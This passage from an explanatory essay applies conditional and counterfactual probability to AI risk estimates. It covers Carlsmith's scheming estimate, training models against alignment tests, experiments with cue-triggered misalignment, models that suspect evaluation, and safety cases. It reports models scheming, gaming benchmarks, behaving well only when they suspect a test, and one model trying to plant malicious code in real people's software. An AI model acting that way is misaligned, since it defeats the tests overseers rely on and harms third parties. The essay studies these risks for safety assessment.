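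The two probabilities can differ when A is vague. Pearl imagines a town with three restaurants. One taxi driver in ten takes every customer to the third. The other drivers take customers to the first restaurant eight times in nine and otherwise to the second. A customer who has eaten badly at the first says, "We should have asked the driver for either of the others." Overall, drivers choose the second and third restaurants 10% of the time each, so conditioning on "second or third" makes them equally likely. But if each driver told to avoid the first restaurant otherwise keeps to their habits, nine in ten will go to the second.

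Pearl's surgery yields no probability here, because "second or third" does not specify a value for the variable. Pearl considers this an advantage, since the instruction is ambiguous and a formula that always returned a number would hide the ambiguity. "If someone builds a superintelligence" is ambiguous in the same way, because it covers many systems and many builders. A counterfactual probability for it needs an assumption about which of them we are imagining.

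### Which chances belong in the average

Skyrms's rule gives wrong results if we take "chance" to mean a statistical frequency. In *Subjunctive credence and statistical chance*, Schwarz discusses a case that Sarah Moss credits to John Hawthorne. A rare disease makes people very likely to perform a certain bodily movement, and anyone who has the disease and makes the movement dies. Schwarz supposes that 10% of people have the disease, and that 99% of those with it and 1% of those without it make the movement.

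Out of 1,000 people, 100 are ill, and 99 of those make the movement. Of the 900 healthy people, 9 make it. So 108 people make the movement, and 99 of them (about 92%) die. If this is the chance of death given the movement, Skyrms's rule implies that a person who doesn't know whether they are ill should be 92% confident that making the movement would kill them. That is wrong, because the movement does not cause the disease. It would kill the 10% who are already ill and do nothing to the rest.

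Schwarz concludes that the rule needs a different kind of chance. The chance of dying from the movement is practically zero for someone healthy and 100% for someone ill. Averaging these, weighted by how likely the person is to be ill, gives 10%. Similarly, even if most buyers of a magazine are women, it doesn't follow that a male shopper would be a woman if he bought it.

The same error is possible with the developers. Suppose a statistician who knows nothing about alignment records 600 deployments and 69 catastrophes, and reports that the chance of catastrophe given deployment is 11.5%. If we put this figure into Skyrms's rule, we get 11.5% back. We may then believe we have calculated the effect of deploying, but calling the figure a "chance" does not make it counterfactual.

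Schwarz admits that it is hard to say exactly which chances qualify for Skyrms's rule. Physicists say that an ice cube dropped into hot coffee will very probably melt, although a few unusual arrangements of molecules would prevent it. Their claim also looks like a statistical one about a population of cases, yet many philosophers want the rule to cover it.

Hindsight creates a separate problem. In an example from Sidney Morgenbesser, you decline to bet on a fair coin, and it lands heads. It seems certain that you would have won if you had bet on heads, although the chance of winning was only 50%. In another case from Schwarz's 2018 paper, a cat spends the night in one of two laboratory rooms. The chance of a fatal dose of radiation is 99% in room 1 and 98% in room 2, but in the morning the cat is unharmed. If both rooms were equally likely at first, the cat's survival makes room 2 twice as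 likely as room 1. We are then 67% confident that the cat survived a night in room 2, so we should be at least that confident that it would have survived a night there, but Skyrms's rule gives a probability of 2%.

*Probabilities of Counterfactuals* (Bradley 2021) deals with such cases by replacing earlier chances with the opinions of an imaginary expert who reasons perfectly and knows everything knowable at the time. We should believe a counterfactual to the degree that we expect this expert to believe B given A. Once the coin has landed heads, the expert knows the result and is certain that a bet on heads would have won. Before a deployment, the expert knows whether alignment is easy or hard, and so puts the risk at 2% or 40%. Since we don't know which, our own figure is the average, 21%.

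This repair makes little practical difference to forecasts because, as Schwarz points out, it is hard to have inside information about the outcome of a chance process that has not yet happened. The problem is more serious for people who look back on a deployment or a near miss and ask what would have happened otherwise.

### Lewis's triviality result

Lewis proved that a conditional probability, such as the 11.5%, cannot in general be the probability that a conditional claim is true, such as "if the developer deploys, there will be a catastrophe" (written A→B). His proof starts by assuming that P(A→B) equals P(B|A) for every reasonable set of credences, including those a person would have after learning something new. It also assumes that A could be true with or without B. The proof has four steps.

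1. A person who learns that B is true becomes certain of B given A. By the assumption, they also become certain of A→B, so P(A→B|B) = 1.
2. A person who learns that B is false gives B no probability given A, so P(A→B|not B) = 0.
3. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(A→B) = P(A→B|B) × P(B) + P(A→B|not B) × P(not B). This is 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not B), or simply P(B).
4. But P(A→B) was supposed to equal P(B|A). Therefore P(B|A) = P(B).

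In the developer example, the 11.5% risk given deployment would have to equal the overall risk of 6.9%. More generally, no fact could be evidence for or against another, as long as the first could be true both with and without the second.

Lewis's proof rules out a claim that has one fixed meaning and a probability that always matches the conditional probability. *Probabilities of Conditionals II* restates his target as the idea that we can interpret the arrow "uniformly", in the same way whatever a person's credences are, and extends the original argument to close some loopholes. The proof does not show that anything is wrong with the 11.5%, or with using it to judge an "if" sentence.

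One response among philosophers, which *Intervention and the Probabilities of Indicative Conditionals* describes, is that "if" sentences do not express full propositions, and that a figure such as 11.5% measures how assertible the sentence is, not how likely it is to be true. Another is that the proposition changes with the speaker's information. Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, supports this with Allan Gibbard's story about a poker game in which Pete must either call or fold. Zack has seen the opponent's hand and signalled it to Pete, so he writes, "If Pete called, he won." Jack has seen that Pete has the weaker hand, so he writes, "If Pete called, he lost." Both seem to be right, given what each knows. If the meaning depends on the speaker's information, an insider and an outsider can give different epistemic figures for the same deployment without contradicting each other.

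There may also be no proposition whose probability always equals the counterfactual number. In the 1976 paper, Lewis showed that if every world has a single nearest A-world, the number we get by imaging always equals the probability of the proposition that is true in a world exactly when B is true in the A-world nearest to it. But if we have to divide a world's probability among several others, as with the untossed coin, no such proposition exists, given some plausible assumptions about supposition.

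Schultheis also argues that Skyrms's Thesis does not hold for every reasonable set of credences. Under the thesis, anyone who learns that an untossed coin would have landed heads must be certain that its chance of heads was 100%, and anyone who learns that it would not have landed heads must be certain that the chance was not 100%. So our credence that the chance was 100% must equal our credence that the coin would have landed heads, which under the thesis is the average of the possible chances. Our credence that the chance was 100% can equal that average only if we are certain that the chance was either 100% or zero, so even someone 50% confident that the coin would have landed heads would have to rule out that it was fair.

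Schultheis replaces the thesis with a principle that allows for context. Schwarz, replying to an earlier argument by Hannes Leitgeb, keeps the thesis but restricts it to people who have no inside information about the outcome, such as knowledge of how an untossed coin would have landed. Neither change affects the calculation of the 21%, which requires only credences about alignment and the risk under each hypothesis. The dispute is over whether 21% is also the probability that some proposition is true.

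### Humphreys' paradox

Paul Humphreys argued in 1985 that conditional probabilities pose a serious difficulty for the view that chances are propensities, meaning tendencies of a physical setup to produce an outcome. A stone thrown at a window has a tendency to shatter it, but a shattered window has no tendency to make someone throw a stone. Conditional probabilities, however, can be calculated in either direction. If we know how often stones shatter windows, how often people throw stones and how often windows break for other reasons, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is that a stone broke a particular window.

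In *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, Humphreys again presents his example of the photon and half-silvered mirror, described earlier. The source has a 50% propensity to send a photon onto the mirror. What is the propensity for the photon to hit the mirror, given that it passes through?

By one argument, it is 50%. Passing through the mirror happens later than hitting it, and a later event cannot change the tendency of the source to produce an earlier one. But if p is the propensity of a photon to pass through once it has hit the mirror, Bayes' rule gives a different answer:

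P(hit|pass) = (0.5 × p) / [(0.5 × p) + (0.5 × 0)] = 1

The probability is zero because a photon that misses the mirror cannot pass through it. The propensity would have to be both 50% and 100%.

Humphreys keeps the 50% and concludes that propensities do not obey the standard rules for conditional probability. Wesley Salmon thought the problem counted against interpreting probabilities as propensities at all. McCurdy, in *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities* (1996), instead accepts the 100% and rejects the claim that the later event makes no difference. Another response is to give up what *Propensities and pragmatism* calls the identity thesis, that propensities are themselves probabilities. A propensity would then be a physical disposition that helps to explain probabilities but doesn't have to satisfy Bayes' rule. *A critique of empiricist propensity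 theories* argues that theories which keep the identity thesis, including Donald Gillies's theory of long-run propensities, remain vulnerable to a version of the paradox.

In the 2016 paper, Bradley also separates chances from propensities, and treats a chance as the judgement of an ideal reasoner who knows all the physical tendencies. Suppose a fair coin lands heads on its first four tosses, and we learn that exactly four of its five tosses will be heads. The coin's tendency to land heads on the last toss is still 50%, but the ideal reasoner puts the probability at zero. This reasoner can also work back from a broken window to a stone, so Bayes' rule holds for chances in this sense.

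Schwarz's solution is to separate two uses of the notation, one for the source's tendency (50%) and one for what we should conclude when we learn that the photon passed through (100%).

The developer example has the same structure. Easy alignment tends to produce deployment, with a strength of 0.9, but deployment has no tendency to make alignment easy. If we impose deployment, the probability that alignment is easy stays at 50%, just as the source's tendency to send photons onto the mirror stays at 50%. If we instead learn that deployment has happened, Bayes' rule correctly raises the probability of easy alignment to 75%. It would be a mistake to read that increase as an effect of deploying.

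### When the two numbers agree

The size of the gap depends on how the decision and the risk vary together. If we have a complete set of hypotheses K, a little algebra turns the two weighted averages into this:

P(B|A) − P(B|do(A)) = covariance of P(A|K) and P(B|A and K), divided by P(A)

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For the developers, the probability of deployment times the risk averages 0.069, and the product of the two averages is 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.126, so the covariance is −0.057. Dividing this by 0.6, the average probability of deployment, gives −0.095, which is the 9.5-point gap between 11.5% and 21%.

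The gap is negative because these developers are less likely to deploy when the risk is higher. If competition instead led them to deploy with probability 0.3 when alignment was easy and 0.9 when it was hard, 150 would deploy in the easy cases and cause 3 catastrophes, and 450 would deploy in the hard cases and cause 180. The epistemic probability would then be 183/600, or 30.5%, while the counterfactual probability would still be 21%. We cannot say which is larger without knowing how developers decide whether to deploy.

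The two probabilities are equal if A occurs at random. Suppose each developer deploys with probability 0.6 whether alignment is easy or hard. Then 300 developers deploy in each group, causing 6 catastrophes where alignment is easy and 120 where it is hard, and both probabilities are 126/600, or 21%. When A occurs at random, P(A|z) in Pearl's formula is the same for every history z, so dividing by it is the same as dividing by P(A), which is ordinary conditioning.

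The two readings also agree if the facts that influence the decision don't affect the outcome in any other way. If deployment carried a 10% risk whether alignment was easy or hard, learning of a deployment would still raise the probability that alignment is easy, but the risk would be 10% on both readings.

It must also be hidden from the person making the estimate. An observer who already knows that alignment is hard will put the risk at 40% on either reading, because they learn nothing more about it from the developer's decision. An outsider who doesn't know this can get a different risk on each reading. Bradley (2021) illustrates this with Jim, a shrewd investor who may buy into ostrich farming, which looks like a bubble. Outsiders can reasonably make opposite forecasts about Jim's investment, as the observers did about Lara and the bomb, but a fully informed expert cannot, because they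 already know the state of the market and learn nothing from Jim's choice.

The two numbers can also agree by coincidence. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, moderate or hard, with risks of 2%, 21% and 40% respectively. A developer deploys with probability 0.9 in the moderate case and 0.5 in each of the others. Deployment is equally strong evidence against both extremes, and both readings give 21%. So the absence of a hidden common cause is enough for agreement but not necessary.

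Schwarz gives a condition that covers all these cases. The readings agree if and only if learning A would leave the counterfactual probability unchanged. The "unrevised" weights are a person's current credences. Once an observer has learned that a developer deployed, those credences are 75% and 25%, and the risk is 11.5% on either reading. If the observer learns instead that the developer held back, the credence that alignment is hard is 350/400, or 87.5%. The probability that deploying would have caused a catastrophe is then (0.125 × 0.02) + (0.875 × 0.40), or about 35%. Before learning either, the observer expects deployment with probability 0.6, and averaging the two figures with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives the original 21%.

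The two probabilities can differ even when someone outside the developer orders deployment. Bradley (2016) warns that an intervention may be correlated with the facts that determine the chances. Suppose government inspectors examine each system, and officials order deployment in 80% of cases where alignment is easy and 20% of cases where it is hard. Someone who hears of an order should then be 80% confident that alignment is easy and put the risk at 9.6%, even though the developer had no say. If officials instead chose developers at random, the estimate would stay at 21%.

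## How likely is an AI to be misaligned once it has passed its tests?

Developers test AI systems partly to find out whether the systems are misaligned. If misaligned systems pass less often than aligned ones, a pass should lower an observer's credence in misalignment. How much it should lower that credence depends on how much less often misaligned systems pass, and on how the developer arrived at a system that passes.

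In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimated a probability of about 25% that an advanced model would be scheming, which means behaving well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. The model would be somewhat more capable than a human, pursue goals coherently and understand that it is in training. Its developers would use the methods that were standard in 2023, training it to predict text and then shaping its behaviour with human feedback on long and varied real-world tasks. The estimate is a useful starting point because it doesn't assume that the model has passed any safety test.

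The figure is a credence about what a process would produce, as with Lewis's coin of unknown bias. Carlsmith calls it a subjective probability, bases it on no quantitative model, and writes of "pulling a number from my gut". But Carlsmith also describes scheming as an "outcome" of the training methods, and Edgington says "outcome" is one of the few words that force a causal reading.

The condition still requires the model to pursue goals coherently, which a developer can't guarantee by choosing a training method. The 25% applies only to runs that produce the kind of model Carlsmith describes. If half of all runs did, and no other kind of model could scheme, a new run would have a 12.5% probability of producing a schemer.

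Carlsmith also assumes that AI development broadly resembles that of 2023, and that developers lack strong interpretability tools, which would help them detect scheming from a model's internal workings. Anthropic now uses interpretability tools in its audits, so the 25% is best treated as a historical estimate. It also covers only scheming, and a model can be misaligned without scheming, for example by seeking reward for its own sake or learning the wrong goal. Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe is a separate figure that multiplies the probabilities of six premises.

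### A test that schemers can pass

Schemers are hard to detect because they have a motive to look aligned on any test of their motives. Suppose 500 out of 2,000 models are schemers, and 90% of schemers pass a certain test, compared with 95% of other models. Then 450 schemers and 1,425 other models pass, so 450 of the 1,875 models that pass are schemers. Passing the test lowers the probability that a model is a schemer from 25% to 24%.

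A fail would be stronger evidence than a pass. Of the 125 models that fail, 50 (40%) are schemers. If we swap the pass rates, so that 95% of schemers and 90% of the others pass, a pass raises the probability of scheming to 26%. This could happen if schemers took more care over the test than honest models with minor faults.

How much a pass should change the estimate depends on the ratio between the pass rates of honest models and schemers, so knowing that 95% of honest models pass doesn't help without the rate for schemers. If the test caught 90% of schemers, only 50 would pass alongside the 1,425 honest models, and the probability of scheming after a pass would be 3.4%. Nobody has a confirmed sample of naturally occurring schemers from which to measure their pass rate. Researchers can deliberately train misaligned models and test those, but they must then assume that these models resemble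 naturally occurring schemers.

### Screening models and training them to pass

Alignment researchers have debated an example with a much better test. A developer has a long list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model. In the test, 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it once training is over. If the model fails, the developer discards it and tries another idea.

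Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 900 are misaligned, and 90 from each group pass the tests. The probability that a passing model is aligned is therefore 90/180, or 50%. Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs between five and six runs on average to get a model that passes.

The developer could instead use the test during training and penalise the model for failing it. Training changes a model's internal settings in many small steps, here to reduce the penalty. The example assumes that any misaligned model that fails has settings very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is then to change the model's behaviour on the test without changing its aims. If all 1,000 models end up passing, 100 of them are aligned, so the probability that a passing model is aligned is about 10%.

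Both developers can truthfully say that their model passed. The one who screens finished models can use the ordinary conditional probability, P(aligned|pass), because nothing has interfered with the link between a model's aims and its test result. The other trains against the test, which is closer to an intervention, so the relevant number is P(aligned|do(pass)). Such training can produce a pass whatever the model's aims are, much as the dealer can make any pot ring by hiding a bell in it.

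The 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, but the 10% is a judgement about how training would behave, and different assumptions about which models lie close together would change it. Most real development falls between the two procedures. Developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next, rather than picking ideas at random, and they usually want the highest possible score. Their models may therefore gradually come to fit the test even if no one trains on it directly.

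Outsiders may be unable to tell which procedure a developer's results resemble. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks.

Screening looks much worse under less favourable assumptions. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, then a pass raises the probability of alignment from 1% to 2%. Passing five such tests would raise it to about 24% if the results were independent. The results probably wouldn't be independent, since a model that can recognise one test may well recognise the others.

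### When training ideas fail together

The screening example assumes that each training idea has an independent 10% chance of working. In practice, one research community produces most of the ideas, and successive runs may differ in only a few settings. Many ideas may work if alignment is easy, and perhaps none will if it is hard.

In the extreme case, there is a 10% probability that every idea works and a 90% probability that none does. Of 1,000 developers in this position, 100 can produce only aligned models and 900 can produce only misaligned ones. Each developer uses the same test as before and retrains until a model passes.

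| Which model passes | Aligned | Misaligned | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| The second | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| The third or a later one | 1 | 729 | 0.1% |
| All developers | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Every developer eventually gets a pass, so the procedure as a whole gives a 10% chance that the passing model is aligned, the same as training against the test. But a developer whose first model passed can be 50% confident that it is aligned. Each earlier failure is evidence that none of the ideas work, and someone who hears only that "the model passed" lacks that evidence. A customer or regulator should therefore ask how many models the developer discarded before one passed.

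A developer could keep the figure at 50% by testing one model and giving up if it failed. But the developer would have to be willing to stop, and 820 of the 1,000 developers would end up with nothing to deploy.

The real situation is probably between complete independence and this extreme, since some ideas will presumably fail even if alignment is easy. Suppose there is a 20% probability that half the ideas work and an 80% probability that none does. The base rate is still 10%. Retraining until a model passes produces an aligned model 90% of the time if half the ideas work and never if none does, so the overall probability is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. Screening is most useful when only some ideas work and the developer can't tell in advance which ones.

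### When it can pay to train on the test

It doesn't follow that developers should always keep their tests out of training. Bayes' rule has a convenient form in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass|aligned) / P(pass|misaligned)

Training on a test usually pushes the last ratio towards 1, because misaligned models learn to pass. But it can improve the odds of alignment before the test. A model early in training may be too weak to fake good behaviour, so the pressure to pass may shape its aims, and those aims may persist as it becomes more capable. Suppose that training on the test makes every model pass and raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. Passing then provides no evidence that a model is aligned, but the share of aligned models is still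 higher than the 50% under screening.

Cost also matters, because screening takes more than five runs on average in the original example and a large run may cost billions of dollars. An organisation that can afford only one run, and will deploy the resulting model whatever happens, has a 10% chance of deploying an aligned model if it leaves the test out of training. Training on the test would be worthwhile for it even if that raised the chance only to 30%.

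Some tests would do harm if developers trained on them. For instance, a test might score models by how few mistakes they admit to. A mostly aligned model with small faults would admit to some mistakes, while a misaligned one could score perfectly by admitting to none. Misaligned models would then pass more often than aligned ones, and a developer would do better to use the first model it trained than to wait for one that passed.

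Developers can also train on some tests and hold others back. If the share of aligned models has risen to 60%, and a held-back test is still right 90% of the time, a pass on that test raises the probability of alignment to about 93%. Keeping the held-back test accurate is difficult, because training on similar tests may teach a misaligned model how to pass it. Developers can also use a good test on models from cheap trial runs, which they never intend to deploy, to find out which training ideas to abandon before the expensive run begins.

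### Misalignment that appears only on cue

A misaligned model can pass its tests without scheming if it behaves well in the situations they cover and badly in others. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such models in *Conditional misalignment*. The title refers to misbehaviour that depends on the wording of a request, not to conditional probability.

Dubiński and colleagues started from an earlier finding called emergent misalignment. A language model given further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, may also start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The team studied three remedies: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and rewording the training requests so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable, for instance by saying that the insecure code is for a class.

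In one experiment, researchers trained models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients and the others were harmless. They then asked eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, instead of on a road trip as in the ordinary version, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The trained model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

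The other experiments used insecure code, and the cue was a feature that the test question shared with the training examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers across the eight questions.

| Model and training | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | Instruction to answer in a code format | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
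| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | The same | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | The same | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Question presented as class material | Near zero | 7.1% |

Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the models looked well aligned without the cue. The remedies did have some effect, however. After 10,000 harmless examples, the misalignment rate with the cue was only 0.41%, though that was ten times the rate without it. GPT-4o's rate with the same cue was also low in the teaching experiment, at 0.3%.

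Dubiński and colleagues also tested "inoculation prompting", which adds a fixed instruction to every bad training example to account for the behaviour. They used a dataset that trains GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when a question uses a certain format. Without inoculation prompting, the model gave Hitler's name in 31% of its answers when asked its own. They then repeated the training ten times with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, and the rate was 1% or less in seven of the ten models. But when the test included the same instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also produced the Hitler persona at substantial rates, although results varied widely between models.

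These percentages measure how often a model gives bad answers, not how likely it is to be misaligned. The researchers knew what they had put into the training data, so a clean result on the standard questions gave them no reason to think the model was safe. Close to 100% of models with this sort of misalignment pass the standard test, so a pass lowers the probability of such misalignment only slightly below the base rate.

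A model that rarely misbehaves on the test can also give many bad answers in use. Suppose that 1% of requests to the first model in the table contained the coding cue, and that the model misbehaved on those as often as in the experiment. A million requests would then include 10,000 with the cue and produce about 2,230 misaligned answers. A developer who tested only without the cue would see almost none.

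The experiments don't show how common such models are, because the researchers planted the bad examples and knew which cues to try. Developers who don't know what is wrong with their training data have to guess the cues. Still, the training mixtures resemble one plausible accident, in which a few bad examples end up among many good ones.

### Models that suspect a test

A sign that a test is under way can also act as a cue. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI also found that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

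A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence only if it changes what the model does. To look for this, Anthropic has had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its audits. A judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and whether this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did so in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. These figures are lower than AISI's 96% partly because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility.

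One criticism in the same post is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, we can't tell how much to discount a pass. The 43% would be harmless if the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, but most passes would be worthless as evidence if it behaved well only when it suspected one.

Suppose a schemer always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of scenarios, it misbehaves in 2% of all scenarios. If we start with Carlsmith's 25% probability of scheming and assume that other models never misbehave, good behaviour in one scenario lowers that probability only to 24.6%. Good behaviour in all of 100 independent scenarios would lower it to about 4%, because a schemer would probably have misbehaved at least once.

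So a long series of tests can be informative even if the model is usually suspicious. But the calculation is valid only if the times when the model doesn't suspect a test occur at random, including in scenarios where a schemer has something to gain. If the model lets its guard down only when the task is dull and harmless, the extra scenarios add no evidence. The developer must also treat a single slip as a serious warning, which is hard because honest models make mistakes too.

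A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make a failed test harder to interpret. If the model does something harmful while describing the setting as simulated in its reasoning, a developer may be tempted to dismiss the result. AISI had to consider whether to do so after a cybersecurity test in July 2026, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people unconnected to the test.

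Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In terms of Bayes' rule, a developer who dismisses such failures assumes that an aligned model would be about as likely to produce them as a misaligned one. That assumption is hard to accept if the model would also conveniently conclude that real targets are simulated.

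### Confidence in a safety case

A developer who wants to deploy a system has to combine all this evidence into a judgement. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine how confident a decision-maker should be in such a claim. They follow the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in treating confidence as a credence in the claim, which on the epistemic reading is P(claim|evidence).

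The claim may itself contain a probability. A developer might claim that the probability of a cyber disaster is at most 1% and be 90% confident that this is true. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to the record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are right 95% of the time. That record measures how reliable the forecasts are, which is separate from any probability that a forecast states. Developers can justify more confidence by making a weaker claim. For example, a claim that allows for some cyber risk is easier to support than "This system poses no cyber risk."

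High confidence in a safety case is hard to reach because the case has many parts. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of an argument that a system cannot help with cyberattacks, which has seven components that must all hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, their confidence in the conclusion would be about 70%.

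That multiplication assumes that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues also added up the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7% each come to 4.9%, which again leaves about 95%. The sum is a safe upper limit on the total doubt even if the components fail together, provided that none of the individual doubts is understated. They think developers would find it very hard to reach 99.3% confidence in each component, especially in those that depend on uncertain future events. They add that an argument with several independent lines of support for the same claim might do better.

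Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this kind of structure, though it mostly uses words where Barrett and colleagues use numbers. For the base rate, it claims that the training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden misalignment that shows up across many situations. It then claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" given the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. Anthropic also cites its experience with earlier models and with models that it deliberately trained to misbehave, and concludes that severe misalignment of this kind is "very unlikely". The report treats misalignment that depends on context separately, and claims only that the expected harm from it is low.

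The four arguments together are stronger than any one alone, but they share a weakness. Earlier models' clean record and the current models' test results are both much weaker evidence if the models can hide what they are doing. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at this. If that is wrong, several of the arguments fail at once, as the training ideas did. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that the models may be better at hiding their behavior, and more aware of being tested, than it believes.

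METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

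The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. That version included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions.

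METR's reason for agreeing matters because a low risk of catastrophe can result from either a low probability that the model is misaligned or a low probability that it could do great damage if it were. Suppose a model that has passed its tests has a 20% probability of being misaligned, and a misaligned model with its abilities has a 1% probability of causing a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.2%. Now suppose a more capable successor passes the same tests and is just as likely to be misaligned, but a misaligned model with its abilities has a 30% probability of causing a catastrophe. The risk is then 6%.

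## How should a multi-step estimate of AI catastrophe be read?

A two-step estimate multiplies the probability that a model is misaligned by the probability that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe. Longer estimates work the same way. The influential *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) multiplies the probabilities of six premises about what will happen by 2070.

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand with reasonable accuracy what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He worries that they would seek power in ways nobody intended, because power is useful for almost any goal.

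| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
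| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. The probabilities for the individual premises date from 2021, so they are now more useful as an example of the method than as a forecast. Carlsmith never claimed they were very precise, and low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also treated the product as a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true, and would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

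### Why every step needs the epistemic reading

The multiplication relies on the chain rule. For three premises it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

By the ratio definition, the right-hand side is P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)]. Everything cancels except P(A and B and C). The cancellation works because each conditional probability is an ordinary ratio, which is the epistemic reading. At each step, we have to estimate how likely the next premise is after learning that all the earlier ones are true, taking into account whatever else we would infer from them.

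The counterfactual reading can give a different total. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Developers deploy a system, and if it fails they try to correct it. The system fails with probability 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy, and the correction fails with the same probabilities. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

| Alignment | Cases | The system fails | The correction fails too |
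|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 500 | 400 | 320 |
| Easy | 500 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 340 |

The system and the correction both fail in 340 cases, so the true joint probability is 34%. The chain rule gives the same answer. The system fails in 500 cases (50%) and the correction fails in 340 of those (68%), so the joint probability is 0.50 × 0.68 = 0.34. The 68% is higher than 50% because the system's failure is evidence that alignment is hard, raising an observer's credence that it is hard from 50% to 80%.

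Now suppose a saboteur breaks every system, whether alignment is hard or easy. These failures are not evidence of whether alignment is hard, so the correction fails with probability (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2), or 50%. That is the right figure for someone planning to stage a failure as an exercise. But multiplying it by the 50% probability that the system fails on its own gives 25%, which is nine percentage points below the true probability that both fail.

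The epistemic reading also includes any effects of the failure. Suppose the failure alarms people into working harder on the correction, which halves the probability that the correction fails, to 0.4 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it is easy. The correction then fails in 160 + 10 = 170 of the 500 cases, or 34%, and the joint probability drops to 17%. The failure is still evidence that alignment is hard, but here people's response lowers the probability that the correction fails by more than that evidence raises it.

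Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises have this structure. The fourth is that AI systems cause enormous damage, which requires that people failed to respond adequately to earlier, smaller incidents. The fifth is that people then fail to contain the problem. Learning that the fourth premise is true would be evidence both that alignment is hard and that institutions respond badly to warnings. But damage on that scale might shock governments into acting. A forecaster has to combine these considerations into one probability, which Carlsmith puts at 40%.

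### The multiple-stage fallacy

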